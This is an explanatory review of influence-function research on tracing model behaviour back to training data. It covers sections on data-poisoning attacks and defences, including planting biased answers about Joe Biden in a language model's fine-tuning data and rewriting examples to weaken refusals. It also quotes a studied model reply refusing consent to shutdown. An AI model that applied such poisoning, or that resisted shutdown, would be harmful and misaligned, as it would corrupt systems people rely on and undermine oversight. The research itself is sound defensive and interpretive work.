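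In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied Koh and Liang's input-perturbation formula to networks in which every layer trains. They replaced the exact Hessian with EK-FAC, a factored approximation of the curvature. In their main test, they altered 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images to try to make a small network assign a chosen class to a chosen test image. They tried all ten classes for each of 200 test images, so the network's prediction matched the chosen class in exactly 10% of the 2,000 cases before the attack. Afterward, it matched in 37%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

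Rosser and colleagues got these results by repeating only the last of ten passes through the training data. The effect generally shrank when they retrained for longer. Data altered for one type of network sometimes worked on another, but weakly and inconsistently.

The attack was weaker still on language models. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with 8 million parameters on short children's stories, altering 100 stories to try to make the model predict one animal's name in place of another. The probabilities usually shifted in the intended direction, but the predicted word changed in only about 0.1% of positions. Many of the altered stories contained obvious nonsense. The researchers conclude that there is no good evidence that current attacks of this type would survive a full training run.

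### Tracing poisoned data to its source

A defender can also use influence in reverse, starting from a suspicious prediction and looking for the training examples behind it. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) tests this on three attacks against CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One adds a small patch to training images and changes their labels, another does the same with a faint pattern across the whole image, and the third alters images imperceptibly but keeps their labels. The defender knows of one test image that the attack affects, flags the training images with the most influence on it, and retrains without them.

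Existing methods often failed. With EK-FAC, retraining brought the attack's success rate below 5% in only three of the six combinations of attack and dataset. Of the images EK-FAC flagged, 0.4% to 3.2% were poisoned, compared with 0.2% to 1.9% for TRAK, another attribution method. Since 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, EK-FAC's 0.8% on the label-preserving attack there was no better than flagging images at random.

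Li and colleagues address this by measuring how each training image's influence on the affected test image changes when they blur, rotate or recolor the test image and give it a random label. These alterations break the link between the test image and the poison, so the influence of poisoned images drops sharply, while that of clean images shows no consistent trend. The method flags images whose influence drops under nearly all of the alterations. Removing these images defeated the attack in all six cases, with little loss of accuracy. However, at most 37% of the flagged images were poisoned.

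In one case, the method found only 19% of the poisoned images, but retraining without the images it flagged stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 81%, the attack still succeeded every time. Only a small share of the poisoned images made the attack work, so counting how many a method finds can understate its value.

EK-FAC did better on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where 10% of the training images were poisoned. It led to the removal of every attack, but also of many clean images. After the patch attack, the model retrained using EK-FAC had an accuracy of 69%, compared with 80% for the new method.

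Panda and colleagues poisoned a dataset for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B by adding 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden. They then ranked the training data by its influence on ten test questions about him. The top 20% of their f-INE ranking contained over 60% of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. Both methods compare gradients at many points during training, but LESS averages the results, whereas f-INE tests whether their whole distribution shifts when a training example is present. f-INE could therefore detect a poisoned story about Biden's childhood that had a strong effect at a few points in training but a negligible effect on average.

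Even the better rankings mix poisoned and clean data, so Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, use influence only as a first filter. They studied document-summarization models whose training data included poisoned summaries that reversed a document's sentiment, added toxic language, changed facts or introduced demographic bias. Their defense selects the 20% of training examples with the largest influence on clean validation documents and runs automatic content checks on them. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the first filter selected 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the type of attack.

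The filter relies on poisoned examples having unusually large influence, and an attacker who knows this can choose poison with less influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poison evenly over examples with high, medium and low influence, the reported recall of their defense fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. Even 73.8% is probably too high. The content checks can only discard examples that the filter retained, so they cannot raise recall, yet the reported recall after the checks is often higher than the share of poison that the filter retained.

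## How the paper was received and how its claims held up

The paper won the only Best Paper award at ICML 2017, which also gave three honorable mentions. In March 2026, the ranking service Paper Digest ranked it ninth among the most influential papers of that conference. According to Bae and colleagues, in the first few years after it was published, researchers used influence functions to relabel harmful training examples, design poisoning attacks, make predictions fairer and learn how to augment training data, among other things.

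Koh and Liang claimed in their abstract that even for non-convex models, where the theory breaks down, influence estimates "can still provide valuable information". This claim is loose enough that it could be true even if the estimates fail to predict the results of retraining. Much of the later dispute is about what the estimates should predict.

### Removing groups of examples

Koh and Liang tested the formula by removing one training example at a time, but people who clean or filter data usually want to remove many at once. The formula's prediction for a group is the sum of its predictions for the members. One might expect that sum to be a poor estimate for a large group, because the derivation assumes a tiny change in weight.

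In the earlier example with the data points 1, 2, 3 and 10, the predicted shift in the mean from removing both the 3 and the 10 is 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25. The mean actually falls from 4 to 1.5, a shift of −2.5, which is twice the prediction. However, the true shift is twice the prediction for every pair in this dataset, so the formula still ranks the pairs correctly.

In a 2019 follow-up, Koh, Liang and two coauthors studied how well influence functions estimate the effect of removing groups of training points. According to Basu, Pope and Feizi's *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), the follow-up found that the estimates are fairly accurate for linear and convex models, even when the change to the model is substantial. In Basu, Pope and Feizi's own preliminary tests on neural networks, the estimates were much less accurate. For a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, the correlation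 between estimated and actual group effects ranged from 0.01 to 0.21, depending on the size of the group.

### Larger networks

The main experiments of Basu and colleagues concerned single examples. For each of several image classifiers they chose a test image, took the 40 training images with the most influence on it, and retrained without each one in turn. Like Koh and Liang, they started each retraining run from the trained weights. They trained most of the networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These are the Pearson correlations between estimated and actual changes in test loss on MNIST:

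| Network | Highest-loss test image, weight decay | Median-loss test image, weight decay | Highest-loss test image, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The small network has about 2,600 parameters and closely resembles the one in the 2017 paper, so the 0.95 is in effect a successful replication. But the result depends heavily on weight decay and does not hold for the deeper networks. For LeNet, which has 44,000 parameters, the result is good on one test image and poor on the other.

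The pattern was less consistent on CIFAR-10. Most correlations for the highest-loss image were above 0.6, and VGG13 had a higher correlation without weight decay (0.79) than with it (0.67).

Errors in solving for the inverse Hessian cannot explain all of this. Basu and colleagues also trained very small networks on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

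On the small MNIST network, they also tested training images from the 30th percentile of influence scores, which Koh and Liang had not done. The correlations were considerably lower than for the most influential images. Some drop is to be expected, since images in this range have similar scores and are hard to rank. Still, the good results for top-ranked images are weak evidence that the rest of the ranking is accurate.

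On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on two test images and found correlations below 0.15 between the influence estimates and the results of retraining. Retraining probably did not give them a usable standard. When they trained the original model for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. A shift common to every retraining run would not affect a correlation, but the runs also varied a good deal from one another, and the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million is probably small by comparison. The low correlations could come from bad estimates, noisy retraining or both. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images to get a clearer signal.

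Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated some of these experiments. They trained each Iris network 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the accuracy of the estimates. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. But they retrained and calculated influence for only the last layer, which makes the problem close to logistic regression on fixed features. Depth should matter less in that setting, so the two results may not conflict. They also found that the estimates were much less accurate on larger networks.

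Epifano and colleagues suspect that the problem is how researchers validate the estimates. While they retrained a network on MNIST, its loss on the test image fluctuated, which suggests that the weights had left the minimum where they had calculated influence. They also give two cases with the same rank correlation, about 0.85, although the estimates follow the true changes closely in one and deviate a lot in the other. They conclude that there is no evidence that influence-based explanations are inaccurate. That seems too generous, since a flawed test does not show that the explanations are accurate either.

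### What the estimates do predict

Bae and colleagues took a different approach and broke the mismatch into parts. They moved from ordinary retraining to the influence estimate in five steps and measured how much each step changed the network's outputs:

1. Start retraining from the trained weights instead of from scratch, since the two can lead to different minima.
2. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained weights, which is the effect of damping.
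3. Take out the effect of training for longer, which also changes a network that has not converged.
4. Replace the network's response to the removal with a linear approximation.
5. Solve the resulting linear system approximately, using LiSSA.

The first three steps change the quantity to be estimated, and the last two introduce errors in estimating it. Bae and colleagues found that the first three together accounted for most of the mismatch in every neural network they tried, including a small language model. For a network trained on Concrete, a small regression dataset, the five differences were 0.079, 0.002, 0.082, less than 0.001 and 0.017, so damping mattered less there than solver error.

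The first three steps lead to what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). This is the change in a trained model when it responds to removing one example while staying close to its present weights and predictions. Computing it means starting from the present weights, θ̂, and minimizing the sum of three terms:

- the average of D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θ̂)) over the training set, where f is the network's output and D measures how far each prediction has moved
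- −(1/n) L(z, θ), which favors a higher loss on the removed example z
- (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖², which penalizes moving the weights

D is the Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from the loss function. For a squared-error loss of ½(y − t)², where y is the prediction and t the correct value, D is half the squared difference between the new prediction and the old one. The first term therefore acts like a training loss with the model's old predictions in place of the labels. The current weights minimize that loss even if training stopped early.

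Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 had stopped at θ = 5 instead of reaching the mean, 4. Retraining without the 10 moves θ to 2, a shift of −3, but retraining on all four points would also have moved θ, by −1. With λ = 0, the PBRF minimizes ½(θ − 5)² − ¼ · ½(θ − 10)². The minimum is at 3.33, a shift of −1.67. The influence formula, evaluated at θ = 5, gives a shift of −1.25, which is much closer to the PBRF's −1.67 than to the −3 from retraining.

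Bae and colleagues found the same contrast in networks trained on 10% of MNIST. For a multilayer perceptron, a plain network with two hidden layers, the estimated changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the trained weights, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Bae and colleagues removed training examples at random, whereas Basu and colleagues had removed the most influential ones. Removing a random example usually has a tiny effect, which makes agreement with retraining harder to detect. For LeNet, the estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the PBRF, but a rank correlation of only 0.52.

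These results suggest that much of the error does not come from the algorithm, but the estimates match the PBRF closely partly because Bae and colleagues built the estimates' assumptions into it. The match does not show that the PBRF is what a user wants to know. They argue that most uses do not need exact retraining effects, and the PBRF did work well for finding mislabeled images. But a company deciding which documents to leave out of its next training run needs to know about a model that never saw those documents, and so does a novelist who suspects that a model learned to imitate her from her books. The PBRF instead describes a model that learned from the data and then adjusted slightly to its removal.

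Retraining is also an imperfect standard for these users, because the result of one run depends partly on chance. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, avoid this problem by estimating what would happen if the same run skipped an example at one step and then replayed every later step with the same data in the same order. In the simplest version, each later step multiplies the initial shift in the parameters by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian at that step. If η is 0.1 and the curvature is 0.5, each step keeps 95% of the shift, and less than 1% remains after 100 steps.

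Earlier methods of this kind assumed plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared its predictions with actual replays of training. For the language model Llama 3.2-1B, it raised the rank correlation between predictions and replays from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried, and from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The method needs a record of the whole training run, and it predicts the effect of a narrower change than removing an example from the dataset altogether.

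### Scaling to language models

Iterative solvers require so much computation that they are hard to use on large language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) replaced them with EK-FAC, which estimates the curvature in a form that is easy to invert.

EK-FAC handles each layer separately and ignores the curvature between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for a single input is the product of two vectors, the values entering the layer and the gradient at its output. EK-FAC treats the two as statistically independent, so it can approximate the layer's full curvature matrix with the product of two small matrices, one describing how the inputs vary and the other how the output gradients vary. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has 10¹² entries and the two small ones have 2 million in total. Inverting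 the small matrices gives the inverse of their product. The method up to this point is called K-FAC. EK-FAC adds another pass through the data to correct the curvature along each direction that the two matrices define.

Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster. They applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest previous application was to image models with 300 million. Because they also had to compute gradients for many training passages, they shared that work among dozens of queries and searched only part of the training data.

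In one query, an AI assistant replied that it did not consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models generalize more abstractly. They checked their estimates against the PBRF, but acknowledge not testing how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they hoped to understand. They expect it to miss large reorganizations of a network during training.

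Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the passages that influence methods select are related to the behavior being explained. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every training sentence they could find that had it. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the full data and another on the filtered data. If only the first model got a test question right, it had presumably learned the answer from the removed sentences. They then ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences by influence, because scoring all of them would have taken too much computation, and counted how many of the top ten had the property. To focus on the property, they used the difference between each sentence's influence on a correct test sentence and its influence on an incorrect one.

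The results varied widely for models trained on about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best influence method reached only 30%, while BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100%. The task was easy for keyword search because the correct and incorrect sentences can differ only in the pronoun. For facts, such as a country's capital, the best result was 35%, counting sentences that mentioned both the city and the country, and keyword search did worse.

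A low score does not prove that an estimate is wrong, because many of the other top-ranked sentences had a plausible connection to the test sentence. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the top-ranked sentences, so they could not tell useful indirect evidence from mistakes. They also trained each model only once.

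### Acting on the estimates

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the most direct prediction of influence functions, that giving an influential training example more weight, or removing it, should change the model's behavior in a known direction. They studied whether four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data by its influence on this behavior, took 2.5% of the examples from either end of the ranking, and retrained with those examples deleted or given double weight.

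The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights produced no regular pattern either. Luo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found little advantage over choosing examples at random.

Rewriting the same examples worked much better than reweighting them. When Luo and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with refusals, the models declined unanswerable questions more often, and the increase was larger than when they rewrote random examples. The ranking therefore identified relevant examples, even though it did not predict the effect of reweighting them.

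They found a similar contrast when they tested how well models refuse harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter model originally scored 0.841 on HarmBench, which measures this. Deleting the examples that supposedly did most to encourage refusal lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the top-ranked examples to discourage refusal lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten the same way.

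Deletion does work in some settings. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models on data in which half the examples were deliberately bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. This kind of training can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They ranked the examples with several attribution methods, including ordinary influence functions. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining made the unwanted trait substantially weaker in every setting. Their own method, which measures influence on an internal representation of the trait instead of on a particular output, did best.

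The difference in data probably explains much of the disagreement. Kowal and colleagues planted a large block of similar bad examples, so a ranking only had to separate these from the normal ones, and deleting them removed much of the cause of the behavior. Luo and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning data, where many other examples may teach the same behavior as the few they deleted.
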